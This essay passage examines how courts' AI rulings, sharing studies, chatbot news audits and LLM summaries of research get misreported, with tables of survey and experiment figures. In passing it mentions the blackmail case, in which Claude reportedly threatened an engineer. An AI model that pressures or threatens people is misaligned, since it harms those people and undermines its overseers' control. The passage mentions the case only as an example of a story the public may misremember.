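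In March 2025 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, agreed with the Copyright Office. Writing for the three judges, Millett (2025) held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that the Copyright Act requires a work to be authored "in the first instance" by a human being. She argued from the text of the statute, under which a copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, passes to a widow, widower or children, and is transferred by signature. None of this makes sense for a machine. She added that no single provision was decisive, since an author need not have children, but that together they describe a person.

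Millett did not decide whether the Constitution requires a human author, because the statute was enough to settle the case. She also did not decide whether building and using the machine made Thaler the author, because he had given up that argument by not raising it with the Copyright Office. That second question mattered most to people who make pictures with AI.

Millett wrote that the rule does not prohibit copyright in work made "by or with the assistance of artificial intelligence", as long as the human who used the tool is the author. People disagree about how much of the work AI may do. For example, some commentators objected when the Copyright Office refused to register the AI-generated images in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. The U.S. Court of Appeals (2025) called such disagreements "neither here nor there" in a case where the applicant had named no human author.

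On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court refused, without comment, to hear Thaler's appeal. The headline of the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) is accurate. It makes clear that the justices did not rule on the question and that the case concerned only works made by AI alone.

Others did less well, including specialists. In *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026), Scott Bomboy, editor in chief of the National Constitution Center, accurately described the lower courts' decisions. But he ended by writing that the Supreme Court "agreed with" the appeals court and the government's lawyer by denying the appeal, which is the first mistake on Amar's list. The headline makes the same mistake, because the justices denied a request for a hearing, not the authorship claim.

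The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* warns readers against the most likely misreading by explaining that nobody has decided how much human input an AI-assisted work needs. But it repeatedly calls the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case a "ruling", and it names Thaler's machine as DABUS instead of the Creativity Machine. Schwabe's *Court Rules AI Can't Author a Copyrighted Work*, a notice about the 2025 decision, quotes the holding correctly but attributes it to the Federal Circuit, which handles patent appeals from the whole country. The decision came from the D.C. Circuit, and the notice links to that court's website.

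The press has a reasonable defence in cases like this one. "The Supreme Court let the ruling stand" is true, and the Court's refusal to hear the case made Thaler's loss final. The Copyright Office handles registrations for the whole country, so its rule applies everywhere unless a court or Congress changes it. Morgan Lewis advises businesses to make sure that a person contributes creatively to any work they want to protect, and to keep records of that contribution. A reader who concluded that purely machine-made pictures get no copyright in the United States would be right about current law.

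Even accurate wording can mislead. In *When Is a Cert Denial News?*, the law professor Michael Dorf warns that when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case and reports say it "let stand" the lower ruling, lay readers may think the justices considered that ruling and approved it. He thinks it very unlikely that any justice spends more than a few seconds on a typical weak petition. Adding that the justices "did not say whether they agreed" would solve the problem. Dorf's example of a plainly false headline is a Fox News story announcing that the Court "Strikes Down Case" from a man who claimed to be Elvis Presley's son, when it had only declined to hear him.

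The *Thaler* case is over, but the Supreme Court could still take up the human-author rule in another case. Morgan Lewis noted in March 2026 that courts were still considering how much human input a work needs to be copyrighted, citing *Allen v. Perlmutter*, which began in Colorado in 2024.

### Bartz and Kadrey: one courthouse, two readings of fair use

In June 2025, two judges of the same federal trial court in northern California ruled, two days apart, on whether AI companies may copy books to train their models. Both applied fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Copying for a new purpose, which courts call "transformative", is more likely to be fair.

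Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled first, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. According to his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites, including several copies of some titles. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned them and threw away the paper. It kept the pirated and scanned copies in a permanent central library, from which engineers chose sets of books to train Claude. Three authors sued, but they did not claim that Claude had ever shown users a copy of their books.

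Alsup ruled on each use separately. He held that copying books to train the models was fair use and "exceedingly transformative", and compared it to a person reading many books and then writing something new. Replacing a purchased paper book with one digital copy was also fair use, for the narrower reason that it saved space and made the book searchable without adding a copy. But he held that Anthropic had no right to fill its library with pirated books, some of which it kept even after deciding never to train on them, and he sent that claim towards trial.

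On 25 June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit brought by thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman, over the use of their books to train Meta's Llama models. Yet he opened the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) by asking whether training on protected works without permission is illegal, and answered that "in most cases the answer will likely be yes". A reporter who stopped at the first page would have reported that Meta lost. CNN made a similar mistake in 2012, when it reported that the Supreme Court had struck down the Affordable Care Act's individual mandate, which the court had upheld.

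Chhabria was concerned about what he called market dilution. A model trained on romance novels can help people produce endless romance novels, which could crowd out human writers even if none of the new books copies an old one. He thought this argument would often win, but the thirteen authors hardly raised it and concentrated on two weaker claims. They argued that Llama could reproduce their text, but in tests it never produced more than about 50 words from any of their books. They also argued that Meta had cost them fees from licensing their books for training, but Chhabria held that they had no legal right to control that market. On dilution, they offered no evidence that Llama could write competing books, that such books competed with theirs, or that sales had suffered. Meta presented an expert who found no effect on sales.

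| Question | Alsup in *Bartz* | Chhabria in *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|
| Was copying the books for training fair use? | Yes | Yes, on the evidence these thirteen authors presented |
| Were the downloads from pirate sites fair use? | Not for building a permanent library | Yes, because Meta downloaded the books in order to train its models |
| Does competition from AI-written books count as harm? | No, any more than teaching schoolchildren to write well does | Yes, and it could often decide the case |
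| Do authors have a right to licensing fees for training? | No | No |
| What was left open? | Pirated copies used only for training; any infringing output | Whether Meta also distributed the books; the claims of all other authors |

Both orders contain important remarks that go beyond the holding. Alsup wrote that pirating a book one could have bought is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if a company uses the copy for training and discards it at once. He added that he did not need to decide the case on that rule, because Anthropic had kept its copies. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) reproduces both passages, and Barry Sookman's *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025) also notes that Alsup did not rule on pirated copies used for training. The order gives a strong hint of how Alsup would rule if a company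 downloaded a pirated library, trained on it and deleted it, but it does not decide that question.

Chhabria's discussion of dilution also fails the deletion test, because even if he had agreed with Meta that dilution doesn't count, Meta would still have won. He acknowledged that his general remarks drew on his own understanding of AI and that courts must decide cases on the parties' evidence. He wrote that the ruling did not establish that Meta's training was lawful, only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and lacked the evidence for the right one. The ruling affected only those plaintiffs, because they were not yet suing on behalf of a wider class.

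Most headlines announced a winner. The headline of Bloomberg's report on Alsup's order, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025), exaggerates the ruling and omits half the outcome, though the story's second sentence mentioned that the piracy claims would go towards trial. Anthropic did win on training, but one trial judge's order does not create a right that other courts must respect. Two days later, Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren as "inapt". Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case* makes the ruling's scope clearer by naming a single judge and a single case, but readers would have to open the article to learn about the pirated books. Fortune (2025) reported both parts of the outcome.

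The most accurate label came from the authors' side, in the Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*. Anthropic won on the question that mattered most to other AI developers, and the authors kept the claim that could bring them money. Writers have to choose between these results if the headline names a winner, but not if it states what the judge allowed and forbade.

PPC Land made a plainer error in covering the Meta case. Its headline, *Court rules Meta used copyrighted books legally for AI training*, is close to the statement that Chhabria said his ruling did not support. The headline is arguably true of the thirteen plaintiffs, since Meta did not have to pay them for the training, and the article explains that the decision covers only them. But an ordinary reader of the headline would still believe that a court had found Meta's training lawful in general. The article also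 makes two smaller errors. It reports that Meta copied 666 books, when the figure in the order is at least 666 *copies* of the plaintiffs' books. It also says that the transformative purpose outweighed concerns about market harm. Chhabria's view was nearly the reverse. He thought market harm matters more than purpose, but the plaintiffs had not shown any.

The Publishers Weekly headline *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* gave both the result and its limit. "Revenge" is colourful, but someone who read only the headline would know that Meta had won and that the judge expected other authors to do better.

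The headlines about *Bartz* left out the piracy claims. In July 2025 Alsup allowed the three authors to represent other owners of the pirated books, and in September Anthropic agreed to settle those claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. People who remember the settlement as a penalty for training on books are confusing it with the ruling on training, which Anthropic won. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's view of training, so it remains the opinion of one trial judge. In *Kadrey*, the June order did not resolve the claim that Meta had passed pieces of the books to other people while downloading them, and the lawsuit continued on that issue.

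### Garcia: a question the judge did not answer

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after becoming attached to one of the app's chatbots. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech that users have a right to receive.

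In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, let most of the claims go ahead. She accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' free-speech rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The companies, she found, had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify.

Conway declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the question undecided. A ruling that it was not speech would have removed the companies' main constitutional defence from the case. Instead, they could raise that defence again later, with evidence about how the chatbot produces its replies and what users get from them. Conway also did not find that the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. At this stage she had to assume that Garcia's account of the facts was true.

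The Associated Press reported in its headline that the judge had rejected arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights. "Rejected" is fair in that the argument failed to end the lawsuit, but it sounds final. The headline also attributes the rights to the wrong party, since the companies were relying on the rights of people, chiefly the users, not those of the software. A more accurate headline of about the same length would have been "Judge lets lawsuit over chatbot proceed, leaves free-speech question open."

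The decision was still important news because it was an early sign that a First Amendment defence might not stop such lawsuits at the outset. That matters to companies because a lawsuit that continues can bring costly evidence-gathering and make internal documents public. Reporters could convey this without announcing a new rule about speech. In January 2026 Garcia and the companies told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no judge or jury in this case will decide whether the chatbot's words were speech or whether they played a part in Sewell's death.

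## Reading only the headline or the summary

Bloomberg's headline about *Bartz* left out the piracy claims, which its story mentioned in the second sentence, so only people who opened the story learned of them. Nobody has a good count of how many readers open the stories behind the headlines they see. The best data come from social media, where a platform can record whether people who share a link have clicked on it. These data cover links of all kinds, not AI news specifically.

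### Sharing without clicking

In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, Sundar, Snyder and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 that contained links. They found that about 75% of the shares came from people who had not clicked the link.

Facebook's owner, Meta, supplied the data as totals for each link through Social Science One, a research consortium based at Harvard. According to Facebook's *Private environment data tables*, "shares" is the number of users who posted a link or reshared such a post, and "share without clicks" is the number who did so without clicking on it themselves. The 75% is total shares without clicks as a percentage of total shares. The New Jersey Institute of Technology's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* put the unclicked shares at about 80 billion. That is roughly 2,300 for each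 of the 35 million "posts", so these must be links that many people posted.

The same release opens with the question of how likely Facebook users are to read the news articles they share, and the answer "Only one in four". Snyder, the study's second author, says in it that many people may assume users check political news before sharing it, but that "this study suggests 75% don't". The 75% is a percentage of shares, not users. If one person shares 30 links without opening any, and ten others each share one link that they have clicked, then 75% of the 40 shares are made without a click, although ten of the eleven people clicked. The claim that "75% of people do not read the news" has even less support, because the data leave out everybody who reads without sharing.

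Many of the links were not news either. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, studied an earlier version of the same dataset and found that 56% of American users' clicks in 2017 and 2018 went to sites outside their list of more than 9,000 news domains and 624 fake news domains. The rate of sharing without clicking is not necessarily lower for news, though, since Sundar and colleagues found that people shared political content without clicking more often than neutral content, especially when it matched their own politics.

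The dataset also includes only links that at least 100 users had shared publicly, a limit Facebook set to protect privacy. To measure the effect, Allen and colleagues took 1,000 links that a representative panel of Americans had clicked on in Facebook in December 2018 and looked for them in the dataset. They found 84% of the fake news links, 50% of the other news links and 23% of the rest. As a result, fake news made up 10% of clicks in the dataset but 2.5% in the panel. Snyder says her team used only links with more than 2,395 shares for the overall pattern, because the random noise Facebook adds to its counts matters less there. The 75% therefore describes links that spread very widely, and the rate for an ordinary article that 20 people share is unknown.

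Some of the people who didn't click had probably read the article. Someone who reads a story on a newspaper's website and shares it from there may never click the link on Facebook. Snyder acknowledged that users may study some posts "via other means than clicking".

Another number from the study has been misreported in the same way as the NANDA pilots. Meta's fact-checkers had rated 2,969 of the links false, and Penn State, Sundar's university, announced that users had shared these more than 41 million times without clicking. Conservative users made 76.94% of those unclicked shares and liberal users 14.25%. The article *Surprise! 75% of social media shares are done without reading the content* reported the first figure as a percentage of users, writing that "as many as 76.94 percent of conservative users engaged in this behavior". These percentages do not measure how often each group clicks,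 because they leave out the shares made after clicking. Up to 82% of the false links came from conservative news sites, so conservatives would have shared more of them even if both groups clicked equally often. Snyder advised caution because fact-checkers had examined only a small portion of the links.

### The earlier Twitter estimate

Eight years earlier, a study of Twitter had produced a similar headline from different data. *Social Clicks* (Gabielkov, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2016) followed links to five news outlets, including the BBC and the *New York Times*, for a month in the summer of 2015. It counted 2.8 million shares and 9.6 million clicks, using public statistics from bit.ly, the service that shortened most of these outlets' links, and estimated that 59% of the links were never clicked.

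The share of links that nobody clicked was 22% in the raw data and 59% after a correction for sampling. The researchers had found the links in a 1% sample of tweets, which was much more likely to include a link that thousands of people had posted than one that a single person had, so they gave rarely shared links more weight. A link with one share has a 1% chance of appearing in the sample, so it counts as 100 links, while a link with 100 shares has a 63% chance and counts as about 1.6. The correction is sound, but it means that rarely shared links make up most of the 59%. The links that nobody clicked accounted for only 15% of all shares.

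Fortune (2016) reported that 59% of links are never clicked, "including, it seems, by the people who share them". The *Washington Post* told readers that "6 in 10 of you will share this link without reading it". ClickZ's *Just because they’re sharing, it doesn’t mean they’re reading* cited this with approval, then congratulated its own readers on being among the 41% who read what they share.

The study could not show any of this, because bit.ly gives the number of clicks on a link each hour without identifying who clicked. Lumley (2018), a biostatistician, pointed out in *Read me first?* that if he read a story on a news site and tweeted it, and no one clicked on his link, the story would count towards the 59% even though he had read it. He suspected that most of the news sources sharing the study had not read it first. Gabielkov and colleagues did invite the mistake a little by describing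 a paradox in which users mention more niche content than they are "actually willing to click on".

In 2016, newspapers ran headlines about whether people clicked the links they shared. Sundar and colleagues later measured this. The newspapers' conclusion was roughly right for widely shared links on Facebook, but they had no evidence for it at the time.

### From "did not click" to "was misled"

People who share a link without reading the article can still learn something true if the headline is accurate. Gabielkov and colleagues acknowledge that seeing a tweet can itself convey information. Someone who saw only "Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works" would have a more accurate idea of what the justices did in *Thaler* than someone who read the whole National Constitution Center article, which wrongly says the Court "agreed with" the lower ruling.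 But someone who saw only "ChatGPT use linked to cognitive decline" would be misled.

These figures can't be combined into a reliable estimate of how often people share exaggerations they haven't checked. Multiplying the 75% of sharers who don't click by the 45% of German medical headlines that make stronger causal statements than the papers gives about a third of shares. But the 45% comes from another country and subject, and includes changes of wording that ordinary readers may not notice. The calculation also assumes that people are as likely to share an exaggerated headline unread as an accurate one, which nobody has shown. Some people also share a headline because they don't believe it.

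Sundar and colleagues conclude that "superficial processing of headlines and blurbs" drives the spread of political content. This plausibly explains the clicks, but they measured what people did, not what they believed. To find out how many people headlines mislead, researchers would have to give some people only the headline and others the whole article, then ask both groups what the study found or the court decided.

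Even people who read the whole article might be misled by its headline. Ullrich Ecker, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, tested this with Lewandowsky and other colleagues in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014). They gave participants identical articles under different headlines. The misleading headlines emphasised a secondary point over the main one, without saying anything blatantly false. One factual article reported that burglaries had risen by a fraction of a percent in a year and fallen by about 10% over a decade, and its headline mentioned either the rise or the fall. The researchers then tested what participants remembered and, less directly, what they inferred.

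In an experiment by Ecker and colleagues, readers of factual articles remembered details that matched the headline better than those that didn't, but their inferences were mostly sound. Headlines on opinion pieces did change readers' inferences. People who read a piece on genetically modified food under a headline about health risks predicted higher future health costs than the article justified. In a second experiment, articles carried a photograph of one of the people in the story, and the headline affected readers' impressions of that person's face even when it referred to somebody else. The researchers suggest that a headline affects how people interpret what follows, and that readers find it hard to correct a first impression.

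These were small laboratory experiments on topics other than AI, so they are weak evidence about how large the effect is in daily life. The difference between factual and opinion articles could still matter for AI news, where the same study often appears first in a report and then in columns about what it means for children or jobs. Pacific Standard's headline for its article on the experiments, *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, was a mild case of the same problem. Readers could take it to mean that headlines damage memory in general, although the article quotes the researchers' narrower claim about "readers' memory for news articles".

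### AI answers as the new short version

People can now read a chatbot's answer, which is longer than a headline, instead of the article. The Reuters Institute's annual survey found that 7% of respondents used chatbots for news each week in 2025. The figure for 2026 was 10%, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). According to Ponsford's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026), the British regulator Ofcom found a higher figure, probably because the two surveys define use differently. Most users seem to stop at the answer. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links, according to Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026).

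The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested such answers with the BBC for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?", were not chosen for difficulty. Journalists who didn't know which assistant had written an answer rated it on accuracy, sourcing, separating opinion from fact, editorialising and context. They marked an accuracy problem as significant if it "could materially mislead the reader". Project teams then checked every significant problem, which removed false alarms but could not catch errors the journalists had missed.

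| Assistant | Answers rated | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant problem with quotes (answers that had quotes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 675 | 76% | 72% | 20% |
| Copilot | 675 | 37% | 15% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 36% | 24% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 30% | 15% | 11% |
| All | 2,709 | 45% | 31% | 12% |

Gemini has a large effect on the totals. Without it, about 34% of answers had a significant problem, and about 18% had a significant sourcing problem. The rate of significant accuracy problems differed much less between assistants, at between 18% and 22% for each.

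The EBU press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) exaggerated by adding "45% of the time" to its headline. The 45% includes answers that cited no source or linked to the wrong page, and an answer without a link can still be correct. The 20% of answers with significant accuracy problems is a better estimate of how many would leave someone with a false belief, although missing context (14%) can also mislead, and the two groups overlap.

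In the follow-up question on accuracy that comes closest to the headline's wording, raters judged whether the assistant had misreported their own organisation when citing it. They said yes for 288 answers, or about 11%. That count excludes misreporting of other outlets, so the rate for all news content was presumably higher. The broadcasters also had a stake in the result, since assistants may take their audience and the EBU was lobbying regulators at the time.

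Which figure matters depends on whether the user checks the sources. Errors of fact or context mislead people who read only the answer. Sourcing faults matter to the minority who click, because they may find that the linked page doesn't support the claim or that there is no page to check.

Some of the errors resemble those in court reporting. Perplexity told a Czech broadcaster that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither bans nor permits it. Reading Judge Conway's "not prepared to hold" as a ruling that chatbots have no free speech protection is the same mistake. Other errors came from leaving out dates. Three of the assistants named Pope Francis as the current pope weeks after he died, and Copilot did so while giving the date of his death.

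In the test, unlike in ordinary use, each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks. Lifting the blocks probably helped the assistants, but the request may have pushed them towards sources that did not answer the question.

The results are also dated. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o during the test, but its free version used GPT-5 by the time the report appeared in October 2025. The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in that test to 37% about six months later. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but with 362 answers in one round and 237 in the other, chance could explain a change of that size. The assistants also refused fewer questions, 3% in the first round and 0.5% in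 the full second round.

In July 2026 the EBU was still using the October 2025 figures in its call for regulation. Advanced Television gave the figures' date, so its readers could at least see how old they were. More recently, Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reported that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement, in ways that subtly lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories. If that is now the usual fault, checking names, dates and numbers would miss much of it.

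### Summaries of research papers

People also use chatbots to summarise scientific papers, as many readers of the MIT essay study did. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models for *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). Most summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and the rest summarised 100 full medical articles.

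The study looked for three ways a summary can widen a conclusion. It can turn a statement about the participants into one about a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective". It can also move a result from the past tense to the present, or turn a description into advice. For example, one abstract concluded that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, leaving out the dose, the comparison and the time limit.

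| Source of the text (100 medical abstracts) | Broad conclusions, plain request | Broad conclusions, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee's best-known result is that the worst three models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures are the models' rates minus the abstracts' 20%. The lowest is DeepSeek with a plain request (46 minus 20) and the highest is Llama with the accuracy instruction (93 minus 20). They concluded that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals and recommended them for this task. That is somewhat generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote broad conclusions twice as often as the abstracts.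 ChatGPT-4.5 did so in only one more summary than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its difference from the originals was statistically significant.

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may cause it, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one. Isch and colleagues later tested newer models and found that an instruction to be cautious did help, so the effect may depend on the wording or the model. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and setting it to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

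For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with human summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical specialists write for other doctors. The odds ratio was 4.85 (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70), and the abstract describes the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations. This confuses odds with probability. If 30% of the human summaries had broad conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many. The same confusion produces an impossible figure elsewhere in the paper, which gives Llama 3.3's tendency as 39 times that of the abstracts. Since the abstracts' rate was 20%, that would be 780% of Llama's summaries.

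*Journal Watch* is also a demanding standard. Its writers did not generalise significantly more than the articles did, whereas about a third of the British university press releases from 2011 exaggerated causal claims. A chatbot might do worse than a specialist but no worse than a press office, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that their comparison doesn't show whether this is so.

A more basic objection is that the researchers judged each summary against the original text without asking whether the original's conclusions were justified. Of the 200 abstracts, 54% already contained a broad conclusion. A model counted as accurate if it copied an unjustified conclusion, and as wrong if it widened a conclusion, even if the evidence supported the wider version. Peters and Chin-Yee defend this choice by arguing that people who ask for a summary want to know what the text says. This is reasonable,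 but it means their rates measure departures from the text, not false beliefs about the world.

Changes of tense are the hardest to judge. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would be misled, since coffee's effect on the heart has not changed since the trial. The same change is more misleading when a result about AI soon goes out of date, as with METR's finding on programmers.

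## Effects on public risk perception

Most of the studies so far compared headlines or summaries with their sources. They show how often the two differ, but not what readers went on to think. The usual complaint about AI news is that the public sees distorted reports, believes them, and so misjudges how likely and how serious AI's dangers are. But people may never see a false headline, or may see it and dismiss it. Even a person who wrongly believes that Claude threatened a real engineer may still have a reasonable view of AI as a whole.

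### What people hear and know about AI

AI news reaches most people in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of adults surveyed in February had heard at least a little about AI chatbots, up from 72% in August 2024. The share who had heard a lot rose from 28% to 44%.

People's own accounts of what they know are unreliable, though. Harvard's Shorenstein Center combined a survey of more than 5,000 American adults with browsing records and 78,000 news articles in *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *Men More Likely to Bluff About AI Knowledge* (2026), 53% of the men said they recognised senior AI figures invented by the researchers. Men and women differed much less in factual knowledge than in confidence. Some of Pew's respondents who said they had heard "a lot" may therefore have heard fairly little.

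The Center found a similar mismatch in its own data. Women were more likely than men to say they had never used AI, but desktop browsing records showed no significant difference. Phone use, which desktop records miss, could explain some of the gap. Readers of the coverage might not have realized that the report is about differences between women and men in using, trusting and being heard on AI, and is not a general test of what Americans know. Landymore (2026), in *The Average Man Is Such a BSer About AI*, also led with the invented executives, which are not among the key findings in the Center's executive summary.

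Other surveys do measure knowledge, but only a narrow kind. YouGov (2026) found in April that 34% of Americans could say what "LLM" stands for and 48% weren't sure. Among people who use AI daily, 41% knew. The journalist Taylor Lorenz replied that nobody needs to know what the letters mean to use such a system. Nobody needs to know it to judge the system's risks either. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) is based on a survey of 5,154 adults that summer. In it, the researcher Ognyanova said that using AI appears to increase confidence "considerably faster than it increases knowledge". People who use AI a lot may therefore feel sure that a mistaken story they have read about it is true.

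None of these surveys asked about a particular news story. To test the first link, pollsters would have to ask factual questions, such as whether the engineer in the blackmail case existed or whether the MIT essay study found that ChatGPT causes cognitive decline. They could then count how many people believed the false version.

### Three trials of spin in health news

The evidence for the second link, from reading to believing, is much better, but it comes from medicine. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, took 30 real news stories about drug studies, all of which made the treatment look better or safer than the results justified. Ten covered laboratory or animal research, ten early non-randomised trials in people, and ten later randomised trials. They wrote a second version of each story without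 the spin, and removed the names of outlets, journalists and drugs from both versions.

The researchers randomly assigned the 300 participants in each of the three trials to read one story, either with or without spin. The participants were members of Inspire, an American online community for patients and carers, and did not know the purpose of the study. After reading, they rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

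| Research behind the story | Average rating, story with spin | Average rating, rewritten story | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trials without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These effects are large, between about 0.7 and 0.9 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual ratings vary), but they may be smaller for readers of ordinary news. When several outlets had covered the same study, the researchers picked the story with the most spin. They also added warnings to every rewritten story, in addition to removing the spin. The standard warning for animal and laboratory research was that less than 1% of drugs tested this way win approval for use in patients. The trials therefore compared exaggerated stories with unusually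 careful ones, and can't separate the effects of the spin from those of the warnings.

The warnings lowered readers' expectations, but not to the level the evidence supports. Readers of the careful stories about animal and laboratory research still rated the treatments 5.8 out of 10, although the success rate is below 1%.

The sample is another weakness. The team sent 80,763 invitations and analysed the answers of 900 people, most of them women over 50. The researchers replaced another 224 people who logged on but never rated their story. If spin made people more or less likely to finish, the two groups were no longer quite comparable. Participants rated the stories straight after reading them, so the trials don't show how long the effect lasted or whether anyone acted on it. For effects on behaviour, Boutron and colleagues cite an analysis of British medical records, which found that patients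 became more likely to stop taking cholesterol-lowering statins after wide coverage of a controversy about the drugs. The analysts thought this could lead to 2,000 extra cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, but other researchers dispute that reading.

The mechanism is more likely to carry over to AI than the size of the effect. Participants could not check the stories and let the wording guide them, and most readers of AI research are in the same position. But participants had no earlier opinions about drugs with invented names, whereas readers' existing opinions about AI may weaken a story's effect. Judging whether a drug works after reading about that drug is also a smaller step than judging whether AI is dangerous after reading about one chatbot. Medical spin is also almost entirely optimistic, while AI stories exaggerate both benefits and dangers, so their effects could partly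 cancel out.

### Experiments with AI risk headlines

Experiments on AI news have mostly tested a different worry, that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in subject but not in tone.

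Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if headlines had no effect, three or four of those tests would come out significant by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi also reported results corrected for the number of tests.

| Effect of the existential headlines on ratings of | February 2024 (3,000 people, US) | May 2024 (3,000 people, US and UK) | June 2024 (4,800 people, US) |
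|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 (scale 1–5) | | +0.25 (scale 1–5); +0.31* (scale 1–10) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 (scale 1–5) | | +0.12* (scale 1–5); +0.14* (scale 1–10) |
| The impact of immediate harms | | −0.42* (scale 1–10) | +0.11* (scale 1–10) |
| The likelihood of immediate harms | | +0.36* (scale 1–10) | +0.07* (scale 1–10) |

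(An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after the correction. Empty cells are combinations for which the article gives no estimate.)

People who read headlines about existential risk thought AI somewhat more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about present harms did not fall consistently, and in the first experiment it rose. Only a drop of 0.42 in May fits the theory that existential risk distracts people from present harms. That drop narrowly missed significance (a corrected p-value of 0.051) and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Hoes and Gilardi write in the body of the paper that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, but the title omits this qualification and makes a stronger claim than the data support.

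Hoes went further when announcing the paper on social media, writing that people "consistently prioritize current threats" over "sci-fi doom". Participants rated immediate harms as more likely, but thought both kinds would matter about equally if they happened. A commentator in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* accepted the finding but called the phrase "totally inappropriate". In the University of Zurich (2025) press release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

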